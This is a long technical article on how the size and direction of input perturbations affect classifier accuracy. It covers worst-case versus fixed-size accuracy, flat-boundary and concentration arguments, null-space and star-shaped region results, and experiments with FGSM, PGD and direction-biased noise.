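# Non-monotonic and direction-dependent effects of input perturbation on classifier accuracy

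## Perturbation size, direction and accuracy: the basic definitions

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "cat", "dog" and "lorry", or scanned digits into 0 to 9. Researchers test how robust a classifier is by changing its inputs and counting the resulting errors. A larger change usually causes more errors, but sometimes it causes fewer. Two changes of the same size also often have very different effects because they push the input in different directions. How surprising these results are depends on how "size" and "accuracy" are defined. Accuracy under change has two common meanings, and under one of them it is mathematically impossible for accuracy to rise as the change gets larger.

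### Inputs as points

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel (three for colour). This list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. The model computes a score for every class at that point and outputs the class with the highest score. Each class therefore occupies a region of the space, and the decision boundary is the surface where the predicted class changes. An input's margin is its distance to the nearest point on the boundary, counted as negative if the model misclassifies the input.

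A perturbation is a change added to the input. It has a size and a direction, so it can be written as r·u, where r is the size and u is a direction of length 1. The size depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring it. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, so for images an L-infinity limit of ε means that no pixel may change by more than ε (Carlini, Athalye et al., *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019).

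Two perturbations can have the same size under one norm and very different sizes under another, so a claim that they are equal in size needs to specify the norm. In a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 1 and an L-infinity size of 0.01. Changing a single pixel from black to white also gives an L2 size of 1, but the L-infinity size is 1, a hundred times larger.

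### A disc in the plane

A two-dimensional example is enough to show most of the possible effects. Suppose the input is at (−2, 0) and the model classifies correctly everywhere except in the closed disc of radius 1 around the origin. The nearest point of the disc is (−1, 0), so the margin is 1.

A perturbation of size r straight to the right moves the input to (r − 2, 0), which lies in the disc when r is between 1 and 3. At size 0.5, the model's prediction is still correct. At size 2, the input is at the centre of the disc, where the model predicts the wrong class. At size 3.5, the input has moved past the disc to (1.5, 0), where the prediction is correct again.

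The range of perturbation sizes that cause an error shrinks as the perturbation tilts away from the axis. A path that leaves the input at an angle θ to the axis comes no closer to the origin than 2 sin θ, so it meets the disc only if θ is at most 30 degrees. At 20 degrees, sizes from about 1.15 to 2.61 cause an error. At 30 degrees, the path touches the disc at only one size, √3 (about 1.73), and at larger angles no size causes an error.

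When this input is perturbed in random directions, accuracy falls from 100 to 83 per cent as the perturbation grows, then returns to 100 per cent. One direction in six leads into the disc at size 1.73, about one in eight at size 2.5, and none beyond size 3.

The disc example conflicts with an influential early account of how perturbations cause errors. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) concluded that direction matters most, and that errors occur for almost any sufficiently large perturbation once the direction is right. In the disc example, a perturbation of size 3.5 is too large even in the correct direction. The paper's plot supporting its claim about size traced a single handwritten 4 along a single direction. The paper also discusses radial basis function units, which respond strongly only near one point in space and so produce regions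 like the disc. The 2014 account assumed that a network is close to linear around an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later undercut that assumption, reporting significantly more non-linearity along the direction of Goodfellow's own attack than along random directions. This doesn't prove that disc-shaped regions are common in real networks, but it does make it risky to extrapolate from a small step to a large one.

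### Attacks and adversarial training

An attack is a procedure that searches for a perturbation that makes the model fail. It usually has a budget, ε, which is the largest perturbation size allowed.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the model's loss (a number that is high when the model does badly) with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves the input to

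x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind and moves the point back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this as a min-max problem, which is to find the model parameters that minimise the average, over the data, of the highest loss any allowed perturbation can produce.

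On the disc, one-step and multi-step attacks can give opposite results for the same input and budget. Suppose the loss rises smoothly towards the disc's centre and the budget is 3.5. FGSM moves to (1.5, 0) in one step and finds no error. PGD with steps of 0.5 finds an error, because it moves right, touches the disc on its second step and stops at the centre, where the gradient is zero.

### Worst-case accuracy and fixed-size accuracy

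Worst-case accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that no perturbation of size ε or less can make the model misclassify. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give an equivalent recipe: find the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail on each input, and count the inputs for which that smallest perturbation is larger than ε. Fixed-size accuracy at size r is the share of right answers when every input moves by exactly r, along a given direction or in random ones. (The given direction may differ from input to input, as it does with FGSM.)

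So the whole difference lies between "at most" and "exactly", and it decides whether the curve can rise. For worst-case accuracy the proof takes two lines:

1. If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, every perturbation of size at most ε₁ also has size at most ε₂, so the larger set of allowed perturbations contains the smaller one.
2. An input that survives everything in the larger set therefore survives everything in the smaller one, so the share of survivors at ε₂ cannot exceed the share at ε₁.

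The argument holds for any model, data or norm. It also applies to perturbations of things other than the input. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) perturb the probability distribution inside a classifier. Their sets nest in the same way, so their robustness function also never increases.

Fixed-size accuracy can recover as perturbations grow. The set of perturbations of size exactly 2 does not overlap with the set of size exactly 3.5, so failure at 2 implies nothing about 3.5. On the disc, worst-case robustness is lost at budget 1 and at every larger budget, because an attacker allowed perturbations up to size 3.5 can still use one of size 1. Fixed-size accuracy along the rightward direction also fails at 1, but it recovers just past 3.

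Fixed-size accuracy is also far easier to measure, since it only requires applying the perturbation and counting the correct predictions. Worst-case accuracy requires a search over every allowed perturbation, which is usually intractable. Random trials are a poor substitute. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, and a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault. Researchers therefore run attacks and report the results. Attacks can miss errors, but the errors they find are real, so the reported figure is either equal to the true worst-case accuracy or too high. A plot of worst-case accuracy against the perturbation budget is called a robustness curve. The true curve can only fall or stay level as the budget grows, even if the measured curve rises.

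### Accuracy as a net figure

So far the disc example has followed one input that the model initially classifies correctly. Real datasets also contain inputs that the model misclassifies, and a perturbation can correct those errors. We therefore add a second input at the origin, inside the disc, with a margin of −1 and the same true class as the input on the left. We then push both inputs to the right.

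| Size | Left input, from (−2, 0) | Centre input, from (0, 0) | Fixed-size accuracy | Worst-case accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | wrong | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | right | wrong | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | wrong | right | 50% | 0% |
| 2.5 | wrong | right | 50% | 0% |
| 3.5 | right | right | 100% | 0% |

At size 1.5, both answers have changed, but fixed-size accuracy is the same as on the untouched inputs. At size 3.5, it is twice as high. Worst-case accuracy doesn't rise when a perturbation corrects a wrong answer, because a perturbation of size zero is always within the budget. An input that the model gets wrong before any perturbation therefore counts as wrong at every budget.

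In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a model's answers for each image before and after the image is changed. They show that the fall in accuracy equals the share of answers that go from right to wrong (harmful flips) minus the share that go from wrong to right (corrections). *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) had already drawn the same distinction for replacing an old model with a new one, using the terms negative and positive flips.

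Accuracy can stay exactly the same even when individual answers change. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, shuffled the order of the image pieces that a vision-language model receives, then asked it 64 yes-or-no questions about the images. The model got 50 right both before and after the shuffle, but two right answers had become wrong and two wrong ones right.

Two perturbations can change a similar number of outcomes but have very different effects on accuracy, depending on how many answers turn wrong and how many turn right. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested models that locate buttons and text fields on screenshots of web pages. Restyling the pages changed the outcome in 698 of 4,680 trials, and zooming out to 70 per cent changed it in 726. Restyling turned 378 answers wrong and 320 right, so accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points. Zooming out turned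 485 wrong and 241 right, so accuracy fell by 5.2 points.

A net gain in accuracy can also hide large losses on some inputs. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found this with language models in *The Illusion of Robustness*. Their perturbation is extra text, which has no norm, but the change in accuracy is calculated the same way. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, gemini-3.1-flash-lite gained 8.5 points on average, but it lost an average of 21.5 points on the tenth of questions where the added text hurt most. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, a worst tenth picked after the fact would show some loss even if the text had no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this spurious loss by resampling the answers given without the extra text, and subtracted it to get the 21.5-point figure.

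Something similar seems to happen with damaged images. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger corruption does more damage to answers that were right, but also moves answers that were wrong further towards the correct option. The damage was larger than the correction. But if both grow with the size of a perturbation, the accuracy curve depends on which grows faster, and that need not be the damage at every size.

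### What counts as a real non-monotonic effect

A real non-monotonic effect is a rise in fixed-size accuracy from a smaller perturbation to a larger one, with the same model, inputs and method of choosing directions, and with size measured in a stated norm. The rise must be larger than chance would produce, and the perturbation must not change the true class. If it turns a 3 into an 8, for example, a model that answers "8" is correct. A direction-dependent effect is easier to establish because it requires only a difference in accuracy between two perturbations of equal size in the same norm.

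Three things can imitate a non-monotonic effect: a weak attack, a badly ordered severity scale and sampling error.

A weak attack can make the measured robustness curve rise with budget, although the true curve cannot. FGSM on the disc, for example, succeeds at budget 2 and fails at 3.5. Carlini and colleagues use the nested-sets argument as a routine check on attacks. If an attack's success rate ever drops as the budget grows, the attack is probably flawed. One common cause is gradient masking, where the model's gradients are a poor guide for the attack. The same FGSM results show a real non-monotonic effect when read as fixed-size accuracy along the FGSM direction, but it is an error to present them as worst-case accuracy. An evaluator who wants the worst case should carry every successful perturbation forward to all larger budgets, which removes the false rise.

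Corruption benchmarks grade the severity of damage in steps such as low, mid and high, and often assume that each step is harder than the last. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) questions this assumption.

Sampling error is probably the easiest explanation to forget when accuracy rises after a perturbation. In the web-page tests, restyling raised one model's accuracy from 63.1 to 65.1 per cent on 390 matched screenshots, a net gain of eight answers. Restyling changed the outcome for roughly a fifth of that model's answers to instructions of this type, or about 84 of 390. If each of those answers were equally likely to change in either direction, the typical net gain or loss would be about nine answers. Wang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which excludes the answers that stayed the same and checks whether the changes favour one direction by more than chance would explain.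 None of the rises they saw was statistically significant. With 84 changed answers, a significant net gain would have had to be about 20 answers, or some 5 percentage points.

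## Theory: why direction can outweigh size, and when more perturbation must do more harm

In the disc example, up to one direction in six led to an error. An image has thousands of dimensions instead of two, so a random direction is far less likely to cause an error. A flat decision boundary shows why.

### Random directions and a flat boundary

Suppose the model classifies an input correctly and the decision boundary is a plane at distance D. Let n be the unit vector pointing from the input straight at the plane. A perturbation of size r in direction u moves the input a distance r(u·n) towards the plane, where u·n is the cosine of the angle between u and n. The model makes an error when r(u·n) is larger than D. Along n, the cosine is 1, so any perturbation larger than D causes an error.

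In a random direction the cosine is usually tiny. Its distribution follows in four steps:

1. Draw d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and call the resulting vector g. This distribution has no preferred direction, so u = g/|g| is a uniformly random direction.
2. The squared length of g is a sum of d terms that average 1, so for large d the length is close to √d.
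3. Turn the axes so that n is the first one. Then u·n is the first entry of u, which is about g₁/√d.
4. The condition r(u·n) > D becomes g₁ > D√d/r. A standard normal number exceeds that value with probability Φ(−D√d/r), where Φ(z) is the probability that it falls below z.

A 32 by 32 colour image has d = 3,072, so √d is about 55.4. With D = 1, the formula gives these error rates:

| Size r | Typical change per pixel value (r/√d) | Random directions that cause an error |
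|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 30 | 0.54 | 3% |
| 55 | 0.99 | 16% |
| 100 | 1.80 | 29% |
| 300 | 5.41 | 43% |

A perturbation of size 30 is 30 times as large as the one needed to cause an error along n, yet only 3 per cent of random directions cause an error at that size. The error rate is still only 16 per cent at size 55, which is about the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

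The rate never exceeds one half, because at most one of the directions u and −u can lead to the plane. Half of all directions lead away from the plane or run parallel to it, so perturbations along them never cause an error, however large they are.

The error rate depends only on how D compares with r/√d, the typical change to each pixel value. If the L2 size r stays fixed while images get larger, the noise is spread over more pixel values and causes fewer errors. But if the typical change to each pixel value stays fixed, r grows with √d, so larger images don't lower the error rate unless D grows too.

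*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves a version of this result for every linear classifier. It compares two averages over the data: the size of the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label, and the largest size at which a random perturbation changes the label with probability at most p. For p below 1/12, the second average is larger than the first by a factor proportional to √d. At p = 1 per cent and d = 3,072, the paper's bounds put this factor between 17 and 38. The normal approximation gives √d/2.33, or about 24.

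Their experiments match the approximation well. They trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a plane, to tell handwritten 4s from 5s in images of 784 pixels scaled to length 1. The average perturbation needed to change the label had size 0.08 in the worst direction and 0.97 in random directions. The ratio is about 12, which matches the approximation's value of √784/2.33. For photographs of aeroplanes and cars with 3,072 pixel values, the sizes were 0.04 and 0.94, a ratio of about 24. Classifiers with polynomial boundaries, which can curve, had similar gaps.

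A classifier can have high accuracy and still have a tiny D. Fawzi and colleagues describe a task in which images of one class contain a vertical line and images of the other a horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the first class and slightly darker in the second. A linear classifier can't use the line's orientation, but it can classify every image correctly by summing the pixels. Its margin then depends entirely on the brightness difference, which can be arbitrarily small.

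A related result holds for linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, with Gaussian inputs, the added error from making a model robust to nearly all random perturbations vanishes as the dimension grows, but the added error from making it robust to the worst perturbation does not.

### Searching a random part of the space

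Some perturbations fall between fully random and worst-case. For example, an attacker might be able to search only some of the directions. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines semi-random noise as the worst perturbation within a random subspace of dimension m, which contains all combinations of m random directions.

For a flat boundary, the best direction inside the subspace is the projection of n onto it. If the subspace is random, the projection keeps on average a fraction m/d of the squared length of n, so its length is about √(m/d). The input then needs a perturbation of size about D√(d/m) to reach the plane. When m = d, this size equals D, the worst case. When m = 1, the subspace is a single random line that the attacker may follow either way, and the required size is on the order of D√d.

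Searching only 1 per cent of the dimensions reduces the required size to about ten times D. For the 32 by 32 image, that is 31 dimensions. A perturbation of that size in a random direction would cause an error only about once in 70 million tries.

The 2016 paper extends the rule to curved boundaries, provided that they don't bend too much. At each point of the boundary between two classes, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays inside one class's region, on whichever side has less room. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere on the boundary. The rule D√(d/m) still holds, up to constants, if

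κD ≤ 0.2 · m/(ζd),

where ζ is a correction that is close to 1 when m is in the hundreds and very large when m is small. The condition applies to each pair of classes separately, so sharp corners where three classes meet don't break it.

This assumption is mild for large subspaces but extreme for single directions. With d = 3,072, and at the setting where the two-class theorem holds with at least 80 per cent probability, the balls need a radius of about 23 times D if m is a quarter of d, and nearly 17 million times D if m = 1. For purely random noise, the proof therefore covers only boundaries that are almost perfectly flat. The rule may well hold for boundaries that bend more, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

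Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four image classifiers, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d. The perturbations needed were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted size. This is good evidence for the rule over the range of m they tried, but it doesn't cover single random directions, where the assumption is hardest to meet.

### Concentration: how accurate classifiers hide weak directions

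The derivation so far considers one input at a given distance from the boundary. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked why so many inputs would have a small margin when random noise almost never reveals it, and they attribute this to concentration of measure. When d is large, nearly all the volume of a d-dimensional ball lies close to any flat slice through the centre, because a random point's coordinate in any one direction is only about 1/√d of the radius.

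They first apply this to perturbations. If the boundary is a plane at distance D and the perturbation is a random point in a ball of radius r, the chance of an error is at most

½(1 − D²/r²)^(d/2).

With D = 1 and d = 3,072, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ at r = 5. At r = 30 it is 9 per cent, which is looser than the 3 per cent from the normal approximation. For a fixed ratio of r to D, the bound shrinks exponentially as d grows.

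They then apply the same fact to the data. Suppose that each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, and that the centres lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at a small distance h from it. If h is 0.05, the balls overlap almost completely, and one might expect the classifier to make errors all the time. But most points in each ball lie within about 1/√d of the slice through its centre, and so at a distance of about h from the boundary, on the correct side. Once 1/√d is much smaller than h, three things hold together:

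- The classifier is nearly always right. With evenly filled balls, h = 0.05 and d = 3,072, it errs on at most 1.1 per cent of points.
- Nearly every point has a margin close to h, so an attack slightly larger than h succeeds.
- A random perturbation of size r moves a point only about r/√d towards the boundary. At d = 10,000, perturbations fifty times larger than h cause errors only about 3 per cent of the time by the normal approximation.

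Sutton and colleagues extend these results to other data distributions and to boundaries that slope gently above and below a plane.

The effect depends on the margin. In another of their models, the two classes fill the two halves of one ball and touch along the flat face. The classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but the typical distance to the boundary shrinks like 1/√d, as fast as the distance a random perturbation moves an input toward or away from it. As the dimension d grows, the error rate for random perturbations of size 1 therefore approaches about a quarter instead of zero. With any fixed gap between the halves, it falls to zero. The gap that protects a model from very small changes thus also keeps random tests from finding the directions in which it is vulnerable.

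Sutton and colleagues also tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a small network for each of the 45 pairs of classes. They then perturbed each correctly classified image along the gradient of the loss and recorded the smallest L2 size, up to 5, that caused an error. This attack worked on 70 to nearly 100 per cent of test images, depending on the pair. They gave each of those images 2,000 random perturbations at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the size of its successful attack, and counted the image as vulnerable if any of the 2,000 caused an error.

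| Random size, relative to the successful attack | Test images with at least one error in 2,000 trials (lowest to highest pair) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 0.3% |
| 2 | 0% to 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% to 16.6% |
| 10 | 4.7% to 58.8% |

Individual perturbations caused errors far less often than one might infer from the table. One photograph of a cat counts as vulnerable at ten times the attack size, but only 83 of its 2,000 perturbations caused an error. Adding random noise during training did not consistently protect against the attack. With a moderate amount of noise, the attack's success rate on test images fell from 87 to 74 per cent when the classes were aeroplanes and cars, but rose from 86 to 98 per cent when they were cars and birds. Accuracy on unperturbed test images fell for both pairs.

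So direction matters a great deal in these networks, but there are more errors than a flat boundary would produce. At ten times the margin, the formula predicts one error in 70 million perturbations, so 2,000 trials should almost never produce one. Yet they produced at least one for up to 59 per cent of images. For the cat, a flat boundary would have to lie at a distance of about 0.6 to produce 83 errors, but the attack needed a perturbation of size 1.94.

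Either the true margins were smaller than the gradient search indicated, or the boundary bends towards the images in many directions. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, give some reason to suspect bending. For a different small network, they searched directly for the boundary point closest to each image. The distance to the boundary along the gradient direction was on average only 1.06 times the closest distance they found. If the same holds for the networks of Sutton and colleagues, overestimated margins explain little of the mismatch.

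### Directions that change nothing at any size

A flat boundary in d dimensions has d − 1 independent directions parallel to it, and moving the input along them does not bring it closer to an error. Some networks also have such directions. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), call a perturbation harmless if it leaves the network's output exactly unchanged.

Suppose the first layer multiplies the d input values by a matrix A to produce k outputs. The null space of A is the set of vectors v for which Av = 0. For any such v,

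A(x + v) = Ax + Av = Ax,

so the later layers receive exactly the same numbers, however large v is. If d is larger than k, the null space has at least d − k dimensions. A first layer with 3,072 inputs and 1,000 outputs therefore has at least 2,072 independent directions that change nothing at any size.

Any other perturbation has a part inside the null space and a part perpendicular to it, and only the perpendicular part affects the output. Two perturbations with the same perpendicular part have identical effects, even if one is a hundred times longer than the other.

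Later layers can add more harmless perturbations, but these depend on the input. A ReLU layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so pushing an already negative number further down has no effect. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest number in each small patch, so lowering the others has no effect. Some of these changes are harmless in only one direction, because raising the same numbers far enough changes the output.

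The null-space argument doesn't apply to every network, because many first layers have more outputs than inputs. The CIFAR-10 networks of Sutton and colleagues turn 3,072 input values into 57,600 first-layer outputs, which generally leaves no null space. Chen and colleagues changed the spacing of the filters in some of their networks to make the first layer's output smaller. For layers without a null space, Chen and colleagues compute the least harmful direction, which is the one the layer shrinks most. When they made the perturbation 32 times larger in a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, the typical change in the output rose from 0.0003 to 0.0105 along the least harmful direction, and from 0.12 to 5.0 under Gaussian noise.

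A large harmless perturbation can also make a photograph unrecognisable to people, and Chen and colleagues propose using such perturbations to hide private images. An unchanged prediction is then doubtful evidence of robustness, because the picture may no longer show anything from the original class.

### When harm must grow with size

Whether a larger step in the same direction can undo an error depends on the shape of the region where the model predicts the correct class. For an input x that the model classifies correctly, let C be the set of points where the model predicts x's true class. The ray from x in direction u is the set of points x + ru for all sizes r ≥ 0. Harm is monotonic along the ray if a prediction that becomes wrong at some size stays wrong at every larger size.

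The set C is star-shaped about x if it contains the line segment from x to every point in C. Brandenburg and Jochemko (2025), in *How to Learn a Star*, use this definition to study classifiers with star-shaped class regions.

Harm is monotonic along every ray from x exactly when C is star-shaped about x. The proof has two parts:

1. Suppose C is star-shaped about x, and the prediction is right at size s along some ray. The point x + su is then in C, so the whole line from x to it is in C, and the prediction is right at every smaller size. An error at a smaller size therefore rules out a right answer at s.
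2. Suppose harm is monotonic along every ray, and take any point y in C other than x. It lies on some ray from x. If a point between x and y were outside C, the prediction would be wrong there and so also wrong at y, which contradicts the choice of y. The whole line is therefore in C.

If the condition holds, accuracy on x under random perturbations can't rise with size either, because each direction can only go from right to wrong. A steadily falling average doesn't show that every ray is monotonic, because some directions may recover while a larger number fail.

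Linear classifiers always meet the condition. They predict a class where its score is at least as high as every other score. Each comparison between two scores holds on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where all of them hold is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex region is star-shaped about every point in it. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) notes that the regions stay convex when a softmax step is added to turn scores into probabilities.

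A region that isn't convex may meet the condition for some inputs and fail it for others. For example, an L-shaped region in the plane could have one arm covering the rectangle from (0, 0) to (3, 1) and the other covering the rectangle from (0, 0) to (1, 3). An input at (0.5, 0.5), where the arms overlap, meets the condition because the straight line from it to any point of the L stays inside the L. An input at (2.8, 0.5), near the end of the horizontal arm, fails the condition. If it moves diagonally up and to the left, it leaves the region at size 0.71 and enters the other arm at size 2.55, where the prediction is correct again.

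If the correct region has two or more separate pieces, no input meets the condition, because any straight line from one piece to another leaves the region. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) cites a proof that two layers are enough for a network to have such a region.

The opposite arrangement, a small pocket of error inside a large correct region, also breaks the condition, as the disc did. Fawzi and colleagues found something similar in 2015 in support vector machines with radial basis function kernels. These classifiers often assigned small pockets to one class and all the remaining space to the other. For inputs in the remaining space, the error rate under random noise could stay below the chosen limit however large the noise, which made the paper's measure of random robustness infinite. Fawzi and colleagues left these classifiers out of that comparison.

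The theorem covers only inputs that the model initially classifies correctly. Over a whole dataset, random noise can raise even a linear classifier's accuracy. Suppose that d is 3,072 and that the model classifies 90 per cent of inputs correctly, all with a margin of 1, and 10 per cent incorrectly, all with a margin of −0.02. With noise of size 11, almost all the correctly classified inputs stay correct and 46 per cent of the misclassified ones cross the boundary, so accuracy rises to 94.6 per cent. With noise of size 55, accuracy falls to about 81 per cent. The initial rise requires only that the misclassified inputs lie much closer to the boundary than the correctly classified ones.

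### The shape of class regions in trained networks

These theorems don't determine the shape of the regions, or sets of inputs given the same label, that training produces. Researchers have studied this by checking predictions along lines and surfaces between images. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) mixed pairs of images to which the network CaffeNet gave the same label. About 80 per cent of the mixtures kept that label, but mixtures of five or more images usually lost it. For every pair they tried, they also found a nearly straight path that kept the label, so the regions seemed to be connected but not convex.

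Yousefzadeh and O'Leary checked the whole line between pairs of correctly classified ships, using a network that separates ships from planes. Of these lines, 11 per cent left the ship region. They concluded that the region is star-shaped, partly because every ship could be joined to at least 220 others by lines that stayed inside it. That doesn't follow in the sense used here. If the line between two ships leaves the region, the region isn't star-shaped about either of them. Each such line is a non-monotonic ray, since the prediction is right at the first ship, wrong somewhere in between and right again at the second. The region could still be star-shaped about some other point, but no finite sample of lines could establish that.

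Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, found the same thing in more recent networks and on a larger scale. They took groups of four images with the same predicted label from six ImageNet classifiers, including two vision transformers, then stretched a simple sheet between the four images and checked a grid of points on it. The whole grid kept the label in only 6.5 per cent of groups for the worst model and 41.5 per cent for the best. After they bent the sheets to avoid the points where the label changed, they could fill all 6,000 loops, which suggests that the regions have no holes that would prevent a loop from being filled.

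If a region were star-shaped about any three of a sheet's four images, it would contain every mixture of the four, and so the whole sheet. When a sheet fails, then, the region isn't star-shaped about at least two of its images. Sheets failed in 58.5 to 93.5 per cent of groups. Where the model labels those images correctly, the theorem guarantees at least one direction in which the prediction goes from right to wrong and back to right.

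These results suggest that non-monotonic rays are common in trained networks, but they don't measure how often one would occur in a robustness test. The lines connect images that are usually much further apart than an image and its nearest misclassified input. A region could look star-shaped for every small perturbation and depart from that shape only at large sizes.

The flat-boundary calculations have a similar gap. Fawzi and colleagues found in 2017 that boundaries near images are flat in most directions but strongly curved in a few, and that different images share many of those curved directions. The curvature condition in the 2016 theorem depends on the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, so a few curved directions can violate it.

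The star-shape theorem also covers only perturbations that grow along a straight line. It therefore doesn't apply to increasing blur, which traces a curve through input space, or to attacks with larger budgets, which may perturb the input in a different direction.

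## Experiments that hold size fixed and change direction

Rotating a perturbation while keeping its size constant isolates the effect of direction. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) starts from random noise and gradually rotates it towards the direction an attack has found. This shows how closely a perturbation's direction has to match the attack's before it causes errors.

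### Noise biased towards an attack

Rossolini's measure is the directional perturbation risk. It uses a number κ (kappa) that sets how strongly the noise leans towards the attack. In this part D is the number of input dimensions, as in Rossolini's formulas, and no longer the distance to the boundary. The measurement has four steps:

1. Run an attack on the input x and keep only its direction, as a vector v of length 1.
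2. Draw a vector z of D independent standard normal numbers and add κ times v, which gives κv + z.
3. Rescale the result to the fixed size ε and add it to x.
4. Repeat with new draws of z (Rossolini uses 256) and record the share of draws that cause an error.

At κ = 0 this is plain random noise. As κ grows without limit, every draw approaches the attack's direction at full size. In between, the length of z is about √D, so the cosine of the angle between the noise and v is on average about

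κ/√(D + κ²).

Rossolini's reference value is κ = D^(1/4). This is far below √D, so the random part still dominates, but it is large enough to tilt the noise measurably toward v. For ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, D is 150,528 and the reference value is just under 20. The cosine between the noise and v is then 0.05, which is an angle of about 87 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no tilt. For CIFAR-10, the reference value is about 7 and the angle is about 82 degrees. Rossolini presents the value as a convenient reference point and doesn't claim that it is optimal or universal.

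On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, 20-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 succeeds on essentially all of the ImageNet inputs. Noise biased towards PGD's direction at the reference value causes errors in only 1.5 per cent of cases, compared with 9.4 per cent for noise biased towards the direction of FGSM, a much weaker attack. Results are similar on ViT-B, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), where PGD succeeds on 99.9 per cent of inputs at 4/255 and noise biased towards its direction causes errors in 1.1 per cent of cases. Doubling the size to 8/255 raises the error rate from the noise to only 2.0 per cent.

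The perturbations in these comparisons are equal in size only under the L-infinity norm. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full ε, whereas rescaled Gaussian noise reaches ε only at its most extreme entry. With 150,528 entries, that extreme is about 4.6 standard deviations, so the FGSM perturbation's L2 norm is about 4.6 times that of the noise. This difference in L2 size therefore accounts for some of the difference in their effects on accuracy.

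The L2 experiments don't have this problem, and the gap is still there. On ViT-B at L2 size 0.5, PGD succeeds on 99.7 per cent of inputs and the biased noise causes errors in 3.2 per cent of cases. Rossolini also tested a ResNet-32 network on CIFAR-10:

| Attack that supplies the direction | L2 size | Success of the attack itself | Errors from noise at the reference κ | κ at which noise causes 25% errors |
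|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.5 | 56.4% | 16% | 12 |
| 20-step PGD | 0.5 | 99.9% | 6.3% | 18 |
| Directional noise attack | 0.5 | 87.4% | 25% | 7 |
| FGSM | 1.0 | 63.4% | 23.1% | 8 |
| 20-step PGD | 1.0 | 100% | 10.8% | 14 |
| Directional noise attack | 1.0 | 95% | 43% | 4 |

Rossolini's directional noise attack adds biased noise while it searches, so that it favours directions whose surroundings also cause errors. A second κ, separate from the reference κ, controls how closely that noise follows the current direction, and the table uses a value of 10. At size 0.5, raising this value to 100 increases the attack's success rate from 87.4 to 99.7 per cent of inputs, but errors from noise at the reference κ fall from 25 to 11 per cent. Searching with more noise samples or more steps than ten made little difference on ImageNet.

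Rossolini concludes that PGD exploits extremely narrow ranges of angles, but the low error rates could also occur with a wide range. Suppose the boundary is flat, perpendicular to v, and half the perturbation's length away. Every perturbation within 60 degrees of v then causes an error. Yet ImageNet noise at the reference κ moves only about 5 per cent of its length towards the boundary, so it would almost never cause an error. This is the √D gap from the flat-boundary calculation.

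The same calculation can be used to estimate how near the boundaries are. On ViT-B at L2 size 0.5, a quarter of the noise draws cause errors once κ reaches 79. The noise then points about 78 degrees away from PGD's direction, so about a fifth of its length lies along that direction. If the boundaries were flat, a typical one would be about a fifth of the budget away from the image. The estimate is rough because the 25 per cent is an average over images that may differ a lot.

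FGSM probably has an advantage at low κ because its direction comes from the gradient at the input itself. That gradient is most accurate for a very short step, and biased noise takes only a very short step along v. PGD searches for the point with the highest loss at the full budget, and the direction to that point may not be the best one for a short step.

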